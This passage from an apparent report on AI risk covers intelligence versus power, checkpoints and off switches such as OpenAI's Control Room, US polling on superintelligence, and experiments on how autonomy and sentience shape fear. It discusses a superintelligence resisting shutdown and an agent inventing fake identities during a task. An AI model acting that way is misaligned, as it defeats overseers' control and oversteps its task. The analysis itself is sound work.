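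*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model to separate intelligence from power. An agent in the model can take resources from anyone with less power than itself. Earlier versions gave the AI this ability from the beginning, but this one sets its initial power at zero to examine where the ability would come from. The AI always chooses as much power as it can get, but that goal doesn't give it the means. It has to spend resources on getting better at acquiring them, whether by trade or by force, and it has to gain enough from weaker people before it can overpower stronger ones.

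Nick Bostrom's account of how a superintelligence would gain power relies on what he calls "cognitive superpowers". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) lists them as intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. These skills could get a system money, allies or inventions, but each of those takes time, and some depend on other people's choices. The paper argues that the difficulty of such tasks limits how fast a machine's intelligence could grow. The same difficulty would limit how fast the machine could gain power.

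In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the high cost of doing so is obvious. A more intelligent program wouldn't replace that equipment by itself, because regulators and other institutions would have to approve the change and carry it out.

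One of the AI Futures Project's two main replies concerns the claim, also in the essay, that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The project repeats a joke from an earlier paper that, by the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a human, since size could mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. This is a good reply to anyone who calls superintelligence meaningless, but it doesn't address the difference between intelligence and power, which also depends on physical infrastructure.

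The project's other reply is stronger. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, such as hospitals buying official prediction software, while the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors started asking ChatGPT for advice without waiting for their hospitals. AI companies adopt their own models at once, and the project expects that a company with a superintelligence could use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. If so, some of the limits outside the system would loosen.

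This makes persuasion one of the main points in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasive ability should stop at the human level, given how far the most charismatic people already exceed everyone else. The evidence from 2025 was mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter noted that chatbots' harmful psychological effects on some users had surprised most observers, while the AI election manipulation that many people had predicted had not happened.

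Another critic, in *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The critic is right, since a slow start is compatible with AI being either like or unlike them. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay but also asks what would follow if it were wrong, quotes François Chollet's remark that AI still "cannot operate without supervision". If Chollet is right, today's AI has limited power, but a superintelligence might need much less supervision.

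Both sides would benefit from separating the limits set by people from those set by physics and biology. A persuasive machine might get people to change a budget or a safety rule, but persuasion cannot make bacteria grow faster.

### Why some experiments still take three weeks

Suppose a laboratory needs 200 trials to develop a new material. Each trial takes three weeks, perhaps because the researchers have to see how the material corrodes, and the laboratory can run ten at a time. The trials will take 20 rounds, or 60 weeks.

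A very intelligent system finds that most of the trials are redundant and designs a set of 40 that answers the same question. The laboratory now needs four rounds, or 12 weeks, which is a fifth of the original time. Intelligence can therefore speed up physical work, and the time saved could be worth a lot of money.

| Plan | Trials | Trials at a time | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 200 | 10 | 20 | 60 weeks |
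| Better design | 40 | 10 | 4 | 12 weeks |
| Better design, larger laboratory | 40 | 40 | 1 | 3 weeks |

The setup in the last row requires four times as much space and equipment, which someone has to pay for and install. It also works only if the system can choose all 40 trials in advance. If the second round of trials depends on the results of the first, a bigger laboratory won't help as much.

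Suppose a project runs 20 corrosion trials one after another, each lasting three weeks, and human researchers spend a week studying the results between trials. The project would take 79 weeks. A system that could do the analysis instantly would save 19 of them, but the other 60 would still be spent waiting for the material to corrode. Better planning might shorten the project, but not to less than three weeks, because one trial takes that long.

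The only way to get a result in under three weeks is to change the trial. The system might find an early sign of corrosion that appears after four days, or build a computer simulation accurate enough to replace some trials. These would be real gains, which sceptics sometimes overlook. But someone would first have to check the early sign or the simulation against actual three-week results, which would mean running at least one full trial unless suitable records already existed.

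The same distinction clarifies part of the argument about driverless cars. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these cars took more than two decades to develop because, for safety reasons, companies had to improve them gradually on real roads. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so progress was probably slow because AI needs far more data than people do. If the project is right, better AI could enormously reduce the number of hours needed on the road, just as the better design cut the number of trials, but it would not make each hour of driving any shorter.

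MIRI gives a medical example of how much a machine can learn in parallel. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years has about 100,000 appointments, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on a year of the service's records would therefore have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of experience. That is a large advantage for diagnosis, but one year of records, even from a million patients, can't show whether a new drug prevents heart attacks over five years.

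Narayanan and Kapoor add that some experiments, from drug trials to economic policies, involve people, and that societies won't and shouldn't let companies run them as fast as they like. People impose this limit, so it could fail if governments gave way, but it doesn't depend on machines lacking intelligence.

### "Just unplug it"

If an AI needs electricity and access to machines, people might reasonably expect to stop it by taking these away. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that humans would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and "go about turning these computers off". An O'Reilly commentary on the "normal technology" essay makes the same point as a joke, asking anyone who notices an AI manufacturing paperclips to pull the plug.

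Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a serious version of the objection that people could stop a superintelligence from destroying humanity, which they call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. In this argument, a superintelligence might be possible and might have goals that conflict with ours. But before it could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down. They could choose differently at each of these points.

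Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is simply "don't build one". In a 2023 essay that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips. They therefore expect that it would want to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They add that a fully automated economy is a long way off.

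The argument shows that people would have several opportunities to prevent a disaster, but not that they would take them. Many people who fear AI agree with it up to this point, and Swoboda and colleagues describe the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause as a practical application of it.

Having several checkpoints is much less reassuring if the same mistake could make them all fail. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five, and people have an 80% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, all five fail only about once in 3,000 cases. But if people fail mainly because they don't recognise that the system is dangerous, someone who misses the danger at the first checkpoint will probably miss it at the others. In the worst case, the chance that all five fail is 20%. The question of independence applies to any list of safeguards.

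Swoboda and colleagues put little trust in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. They think it would probably find ways to get resources, and would expect an attempt to switch it off, because it would by definition be much better than people at planning and persuasion. As the earlier switch-off example showed, it might have reason to resist even if it felt no fear.

They are right that people could not safely assume the system would sit and wait, but they move too quickly from intelligence to power. They say a superintelligence would probably acquire resources "without human assistance", then describe it making money in financial markets and swaying public opinion. Both of those involve people, and even a system that could forecast share prices would need somebody to run the factory that makes computer chips.

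Richards and colleagues therefore have a point about AI's dependence on people, though it is less reassuring than they suggest. A system that needed people to run power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, and might pay them, but would have no reason to let them make the important decisions. So its dependence would protect people much better against extinction than against a permanent loss of human control, which also counts as an existential risk under the broader definition. Swoboda and colleagues limit the term to extinction, and the argument is strongest under that definition.

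Swoboda and colleagues find Pinker's checkpoint more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to build it. Models sometimes develop abilities that their makers didn't predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. No leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no good reason to trust the companies to act responsibly when the stakes are highest.

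The events of 2026 make that judgement look a little too harsh. In September, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Sceptics of the industry had doubted that the company would sacrifice a product launch in this way. However, the model already existed by then, and Pinker's advice applies before a model is built. One company's restraint also doesn't bind its competitors.

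### Keeping an off switch

Somebody has to build a computer's off switch, keep it working as the system grows, and be willing to use it.

In November 2026, OpenAI described a switch of this kind in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system tracks all work models do on the company's research computers and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops too, as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the handle.

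A large data centre may run many jobs across thousands of machines, so physically pulling the plug would be a clumsy way to stop one of them. Control Room is good evidence that a company can develop a better method if it puts in the work, and also evidence that the work was necessary.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring system decides to intervene. If nobody notices a problem for two hours, the total is two hours and 35 seconds. Stopping the output also doesn't undo what a system has already done. Any emails it sent will remain sent, and any payments it made may be hard to recover.

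In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital traded for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. MIRI uses the case as an example of automated trading that nearly bankrupted a company "faster than any human could react". The engineers did react, but they didn't know what was causing the trouble, and one of their attempted repairs made it worse. This was ordinary software that did nothing to resist being shut down, so the case shows that people can take too long to decide to use an off switch even when the machine doesn't resist.

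A switch also has limited reach. Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, so it can't stop another company's models. A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't switch off the copies other people run. OpenAI doesn't rely on the switch alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of safeguards, including isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them when staff use them, and blocking misuse after release. These layers help most if they don't all depend on someone spotting the same warning sign.

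The hardest part of maintaining an off switch for AI may be staying willing to use it. A company can turn off an experiment with little loss, but turning off a system that thousands of hospitals use to schedule operations could harm patients, even if leaving it on might be worse. Swoboda and colleagues warn that a superintelligence could become so embedded in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. It could become embedded without any scheming, because people tend to build their work around useful tools.

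OpenAI already shows signs of this. The typical researcher there would give up a large share of the team's computing power or staff to keep its coding agents. Those researchers could probably still switch the agents off for a day easily enough, but a manager who wanted to switch them off for a year because of a warning that might be false would have a much harder time.

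## What the public believes about superintelligence

Polls from 2026 clearly show that most Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but they show much less about what people fear. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity could be thinking of an armed robot or of a terrorist using a chatbot.

### What people picture

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February to say in their own words what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Another 7% thought of images and videos, and 6% of generative AI or language models. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although many newspaper articles are illustrated with robots.

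Between 16 and 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens from its opt-in panel how well AI thinks. A third said AI was better at thinking than the average person, 29% said it was worse and 25% saw no difference. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% rated AI above humans and 18% below. Opinion was more divided on complex reasoning, where 33% rated AI above humans and 28% below. On creativity, respondents favoured humans by 37% to 25%. People who used AI a lot rated it higher on all three.

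The near-even split on complex reasoning looks out of date for systems that can solve open problems in mathematics, but less so for systems that fail at Epoch AI's office work. The answers also depend on what people think of the human in the comparison. In the same poll, 52% said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 19% said it was worse. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was better.

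Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking what people think AI is. They surveyed 2,519 US adults online in October 2025. About 42% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Only 20% agreed that such systems can tell right from wrong. Yet 65% agreed that a system should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions.

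Holding something responsible is odd if it can't tell right from wrong, but respondents may have meant only that somebody should pay for the damage. The first statement is ambiguous too. In the July 2026 incident, people told Mythos 5 to solve a cybersecurity challenge, but nobody told it to invent fake identities. A respondent who knew all about the case could reasonably have agreed or disagreed that the system did only what humans told it to do.

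### The warnings of September 2026

September's polls followed a series of public warnings from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from the company. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

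The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore reports that another 22% put the risk at very small or nil.

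Landymore's headline overstates these results. The largest group among the 63% chose "moderate", and someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified. The poll didn't measure how strongly people felt about the danger or how often they thought about it.

The poll also doesn't show that the warnings frightened anybody, because no earlier round included the same question. A longer comparison suggests that fear has grown only among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. The figure has since risen to 61% for liberals and is now 44% for conservatives. Both groups have lived through the same improvements in AI, so the technology alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried.

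About half of the people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, so relatively few people seem to share James O'Sullivan's suspicion that such warnings serve the companies. But *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll report released on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. The two findings are compatible, since people might distrust the owner of a chemical plant and still believe him when he says it could explode.

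### Where people locate the danger

Quinnipiac's pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" They found that 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. They also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. More people chose humans using AI (52%) than AI agents (33%), while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

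More respondents thought the worse danger was humans using AI as a weapon than AI acting on its own, which is close to the view Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun recommended in 2019. These answers are evidence against the idea that the public mainly fears malicious machines. But the question only asked which danger was worse, so people who chose humans may also fear autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

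The 33% who chose autonomous agents didn't necessarily expect AI to be malicious. The July incident involved an autonomous agent but no evidence of malice. A respondent who feared more incidents like that one would have given the same answer as one who feared malicious AI.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) tracked the views of more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and let people explain their fears in their own words. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is under too little control and regulation. None of these concerns depends on AI hating people. But "safe" is a broad word, and someone who says a chatbot isn't safe may be thinking of bad medical advice rather than extinction.

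People also seem able to imagine harm that nobody intended. In a survey by Eom and colleagues, about 70% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences.

### What people want done

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said it about promoting innovation.

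Views on how fast AI is advancing had hardly changed since February. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" that month, 19% said "about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure. If opinion was otherwise stable between the two polls, the people who were unsure in February mostly resemble those who gave one of the more relaxed answers in October.

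A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adults, in which 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Among people who used AI many times a month or almost every day, 63% said too little. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August, compared with 50% of Americans overall, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't be the main reason for the worry.

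These polls covered AI in general. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI in particular, between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of the key terms. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, and 49% expected it within five years.

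The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its summary figure should be read carefully. The 64% combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superhuman AI, which are very different policies. In the institute's separate figures for expert-level AI, 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable and 17% wanted it never developed, so most of the opposition to expert-level AI was conditional.

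When the institute asked people to rate reasons against developing advanced AI, the highest-rated ones concerned human extinction, people becoming enfeebled, and the concentration of power. The pollsters supplied these reasons, whereas the Civiqs respondents had to think of their own, which were more everyday. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes people's knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". Many of the people who rated extinction as a reason may have given it little thought before being asked.

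### How the wording moves the answers

A poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, is an unusually clear example of how wording can affect answers. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters over web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The poll compared three policies in pairs: no regulation of AI systems, mandatory safety measures, and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems (AI Policy Institute, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

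When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. Voters preferred mandatory safety measures to no regulation by 78% to 8%. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer a ban, and an opponent that 21% do, both citing answers the same people gave on the same day.

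AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the same effect with data centres. It found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built without AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards.

The institute stresses that support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight wordings. That is good evidence of a real majority, but the range excludes a question on shared international safety standards, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Some of its other questions were leading. In one, 84% agreed with a single statement that there was a "serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk was addressed. Respondents who wanted Congress to look into the matter but doubted that the risk was serious had no good way to answer.

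In response to another question, 82% of voters agreed that companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. But voters may not agree on when AI becomes smarter than humans. In YouGov's July poll, a third of Americans thought AI was already better at thinking than the average person. Some of the 82% may have been thinking of AI in the distant future, and others of the next version of ChatGPT.

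Support for stopping AI development also depends heavily on whether people can choose to slow it down instead, so polls can report different levels of support without any of them being simply wrong. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, against 31% who wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices later that month, the most popular was to slow down, with 47%, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe.

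General questions about AI vary in the same way. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. The table shows four recent polls, two of them from Roser's comparison.

| Poll | Question | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center (2026), June | More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life? | 9% | 37% | 52% |
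| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Will AI's effect on the US be positive or negative? | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | More excited about AI's growth or more concerned about the risks? | 18% | 19% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Will AI do more good or more harm in your daily life? | 34% | not offered | 53% |

The wording of the middle answer also matters. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" suits anyone with mixed feelings. About half as many people chose the AI Policy Institute's "totally neutral", which suits only those with hardly any feelings on the subject.

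Polls that ask whether AI does "more harm than good" get different results. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten Americans said it does in this year's survey by Gallup and Bentley University, compared with 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll. Gallup offered a middle answer, which probably explains much of the difference.

More people were negative than positive in all five of Roser's surveys, regardless of the wording. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one, and now they do so by more than five to one. The comparison isn't perfect because Pew's earlier question included a short definition and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the definition is unlikely to explain such a large change.

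Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit people. Roser used only surveys of randomly recruited people and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. YouGov's results come from an opt-in panel, so a four-point lead for AI in one of its polls means very little. Opt-in samples don't always exaggerate alarm, though, as the Prolific sample in the AIMS comparison showed.

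All these polls surveyed Americans. The companies that build the leading models are based in the United States, and its president calls the warnings a hoax, so Americans' answers are a poor guide to opinion in Nigeria or South Korea.

### Measuring worry without measuring understanding

Answers to general questions about AI reflect many fears at once, including some that have nothing to do with superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He could imagine self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 day and night. Someone with that concern has an excellent reason to say that AI is developing too fast, whatever they believe about superintelligence. In the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, 61% children's safety online and 58% employment.

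A question about human survival excludes fears about jobs and privacy, but it still mixes very different beliefs. The 73% may include both someone who is "very concerned" because of *The Terminator* and someone who has read about instrumental convergence and concluded that a system with a harmless-sounding goal could resist being switched off. Because of the question's wording, it could also include people who think a disaster is very unlikely. Someone who puts the odds at one in a thousand might still be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" end humanity.

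Pew's February answers don't show what people picture when they worry about human survival. Even if all of the 8% who first thought of robots or science fiction were also worried about human survival, they would make up only about a ninth of the worried. But killer robots may play a larger part in the fear than this figure suggests, because Pew asked about AI in general. A person who first thinks of ChatGPT may think of *The Terminator* as soon as a pollster mentions human survival.

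Quinnipiac also found that 25% of respondents were not so concerned or not concerned at all, but the figures don't show why. Some of them may have weighed the arguments and decided that people will keep control. Others may think that a program without a body can't hurt anyone, or that a machine without feelings can't want to. Campaigners who worry about AI tend to assume that unworried people are confused, and sceptics tend to assume the same about worried people, but these figures can't confirm either assumption.

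A few polls have come close to asking people directly about these beliefs, as Dreksler and colleagues did for consciousness. In a California Insider poll, 76% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop objectives that humans had not specified, and 79% agreed that AI would at some point act against human interests. But the outlet polled its own readers, so the results don't represent the public. None of the national figures here shows how many people think AI must have a body, hate people or create itself before it can be dangerous.

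Pollsters could find out fairly cheaply what the public believes about superintelligence. They would do best to start with an open question, such as "How, if at all, could AI come to threaten human survival?", because a list of possible answers would suggest ideas to respondents. They could then count how many answers mention robots, malice, accidents, human misuse or a machine that makes itself, and afterwards ask about each belief directly.

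| Belief to measure | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Danger requires a body | Could an AI with no robot body, connected only to the internet, cause the deaths of millions of people? |
| Danger requires hatred | Could an AI cause the deaths of millions of people without wanting to hurt anyone? |
| Danger requires self-creation | Could an AI cause the deaths of millions of people if human engineers had designed and trained every version of it? |

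Each question would need a "don't know" option, since many people will never have thought about it. People who are frightened of AI might still say yes to everything. To get round this, pollsters could split a sample randomly in half, give each half an almost identical description of an AI system, with a robot body in only one version, and ask how dangerous the system is. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. A larger gap would show that the body affects how dangerous people think AI is, even if few would say so when asked.

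Comparing these answers with responses to the usual question about human survival would give the most useful results. If most unconcerned people said that an AI without a body couldn't kill anyone, much of the public's lack of concern would rest on a mistake about what software can do. If most worried people thought an AI would have to hate people before it would kill them, learning that machines feel no hatred might wrongly reassure them.

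## How beliefs about AI's nature affect fear and support for regulation

Suppose a poll found that people who think AI has feelings are also more afraid of it. The belief might cause the fear, the fear might make people quicker to see a mind in a machine, or science fiction might have produced both. An experiment can separate these explanations. If researchers randomly choose who reads that a machine has feelings, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including the films they have watched. A difference in fear too large to be chance would then have to come from the description.

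Psychologists have run several experiments on how people respond to machines that act on their own, feel things or look human, though none tested responses to a superintelligence. A machine that acts on its own makes people a little more afraid of AI. It is much less clear whether a machine with feelings does the same, and neither acting on its own nor having feelings reliably increases support for bans.

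### Agency and experience

Mind perception is how people judge whether something has a mind and what that mind can do. Psychologists often divide these judgements into two dimensions. Agency covers thinking, planning and self-control, while experience covers feelings such as pain, hunger and pleasure. A newborn baby seems to have plenty of experience and very little agency, and a chess program the reverse.

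A well-known version of this division comes from the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), they asked people to rate the minds of 13 characters, including a fetus, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot.

The experiments suggest that many people don't distinguish superintelligence, which is mostly about agency, from consciousness, which is about experience.

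### An assistant called Corion

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues presented the two dimensions separately, calling them autonomy and sentience. They ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults recruited through Prolific and publicly recorded their hypotheses in advance.

The researchers began with three smaller pilot studies to find out what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to ordinary people. Participants associated autonomy with independence, self-control and making one's own choices. They associated sentience mainly with emotions, pleasure and pain, but also with free will and human-like intelligence. So people already counted some autonomy and intelligence as part of sentience before they had read about a particular machine.

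The main experiments were about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In the first, 254 people each read one of two descriptions of it. In one, Corion could never turn itself on, so when a breeze cooled the room, it stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. In the other, Corion turned itself on when the breeze came, stopped doing mathematics and spent a long time reading about wind and heat.

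Everyone then read about Corion's day at work, which went well until the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Next, they answered questions about robots and AI in general. To measure perceived threat, Pauketat and colleagues asked participants to rate three statements from 1 to 7, including one that robots and AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people". Three more statements measured support for global bans on advanced developments such as "AI-enhanced humans".

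People who read about the autonomous Corion saw AI as more of a threat (effect size d = 0.28). They also supported bans slightly more (d = 0.12), but a difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

The second experiment, with 256 new participants, varied sentience and did not mention autonomy. One Corion felt nothing when the breeze came, while the other felt "intense pleasure" and stayed mildly content for a long time afterwards. The sentient Corion raised perceived threat (d = 0.32) and support for bans (d = 0.30).

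To calculate d, researchers divide the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. A d of 0.3 is fairly small, about half a point out of seven on these scales. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the sentient Corion would see more threat about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had made no difference.

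### Why the effect of sentience disappeared

In the first two experiments, people learned about only one property and could guess the other. In the third, Pauketat and colleagues told 741 people about both, describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy again raised perceived threat and had no clear effect on support for bans. Sentience no longer affected perceived threat, and it slightly lowered support for bans, whereas it had raised support earlier.

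Pauketat and colleagues wondered whether their labels had caused the change. The descriptions named autonomy and sentience as separate properties, which might have confused people who think the two go together. They removed the labels and repeated the experiment with 1,451 people. Autonomy again raised perceived threat, but only just. Sentience had no clear effect on it, and neither property affected support for bans.

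The table gives the effect sizes, with those for experiments 3 and 4 converted approximately from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy and perceived threat | Autonomy and support for bans | Sentience and perceived threat | Sentience and support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | no clear effect (0.12) | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | 0.32 | 0.30 |
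| 3 | 741 | about 0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | about −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | about 0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Describing AI as autonomous raised perceived threat in every experiment, but the effect was weakest in the largest one (d = 0.11). With an effect that small, a random reader of the autonomous version would see more threat than a random reader of the other version only about 53% of the time.

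Pauketat and colleagues also pooled 42 effects from all four experiments. On average, sentience had a larger effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). The average covers seven outcomes, including how people rated Corion's own mind, which changed enormously. The pooled analysis has no separate figure for perceived threat or for support for bans, so it would be wrong for a journalist to report that people fear sentient machines more than autonomous ones.

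### How people infer one property from another

In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised people's ratings of its sentience by about 30 points out of 100. In the second, describing it as sentient raised their ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. The effect sizes were 1.30 and 1.64, several times larger than any effect on fear.

Some of this inference was reasonable. The autonomous Corion reacted to a breeze, so readers could fairly conclude that it sensed something, and the sentience score included perception as well as pain. But a thermostat also reacts to a breeze, and few people would conclude that it can suffer. The wording also encouraged readers to imagine a person by calling Corion "themselves" and describing what Corion "decided".

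People inferred autonomy from sentience, and sentience from autonomy, much less strongly when they had information about both. The effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to roughly 0.4, and the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell from 1.30 to about 0.25. People seem to have used one property to judge the other mainly when they lacked information about the other.

In the second experiment, people may have feared the sentient Corion because they assumed it would also act independently. In the later experiments, half of those who read about a sentient Corion also read that it couldn't act independently, which could explain why sentience stopped frightening people. Pauketat and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and some exploratory analyses of the fourth experiment support it.

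The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive. ChatGPT became famous between the second and third experiments, which could have changed how people reacted to a machine with feelings. The exploratory analyses also rely on people's impressions of Corion's autonomy, which researchers can't assign at random the way they can assign descriptions. The results of the second experiment could also have been partly due to chance, since both effects were fairly close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

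If the explanation is right, some people who say they fear conscious AI mainly fear AI that nobody controls. They might include many of the 59% of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues who thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous. Their fear would be more sensible than it sounds. The autonomous Corion turns itself on and replaces its assigned goal with another, and a powerful system that did this would be hard to control whether or not it had subjective experience.

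Believing that machines have feelings can also make people more sympathetic to them. In three experiments, participants who read about a sentient Corion were more inclined to say that fairness applies to robots and AIs. Sympathy might explain why describing Corion as sentient slightly reduced support for bans in the third experiment, though Pauketat and colleagues didn't test this.

### What the experiments leave out

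Every version of Corion had the skills of an ordinary office assistant, so the experiments can't show how people would react to a superintelligence, or how much more they would fear a machine that hated people, had a robot body or rebuilt itself. Pauketat and colleagues call for research on whether autonomy and sentience interact with other capacities, including intelligence.

The description of the sentient Corion included one superhuman ability, "unlimited sensing capacities". This makes the results harder to interpret, because people might find a machine with that ability threatening even if it had no feelings. The measure of support for bans has a similar problem, since one of its three statements proposed a ban on AI sentience. When Pauketat and colleagues removed that statement from the first experiment's analysis, the results were consistent with the originals. They asked only about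 bans, so the experiments can't show whether either property affects support for milder measures such as safety tests.

A few experiments come closer to studying reactions to superhuman ability. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke describes two online experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, about robots that can read human minds. People found these robots eerie. They were less averse to robots that read emotions, which humans do all the time. But finding a robot eerie is different from expecting it to harm anyone, and a robot with one superhuman skill could still be bad at everything else.

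### Robot bodies

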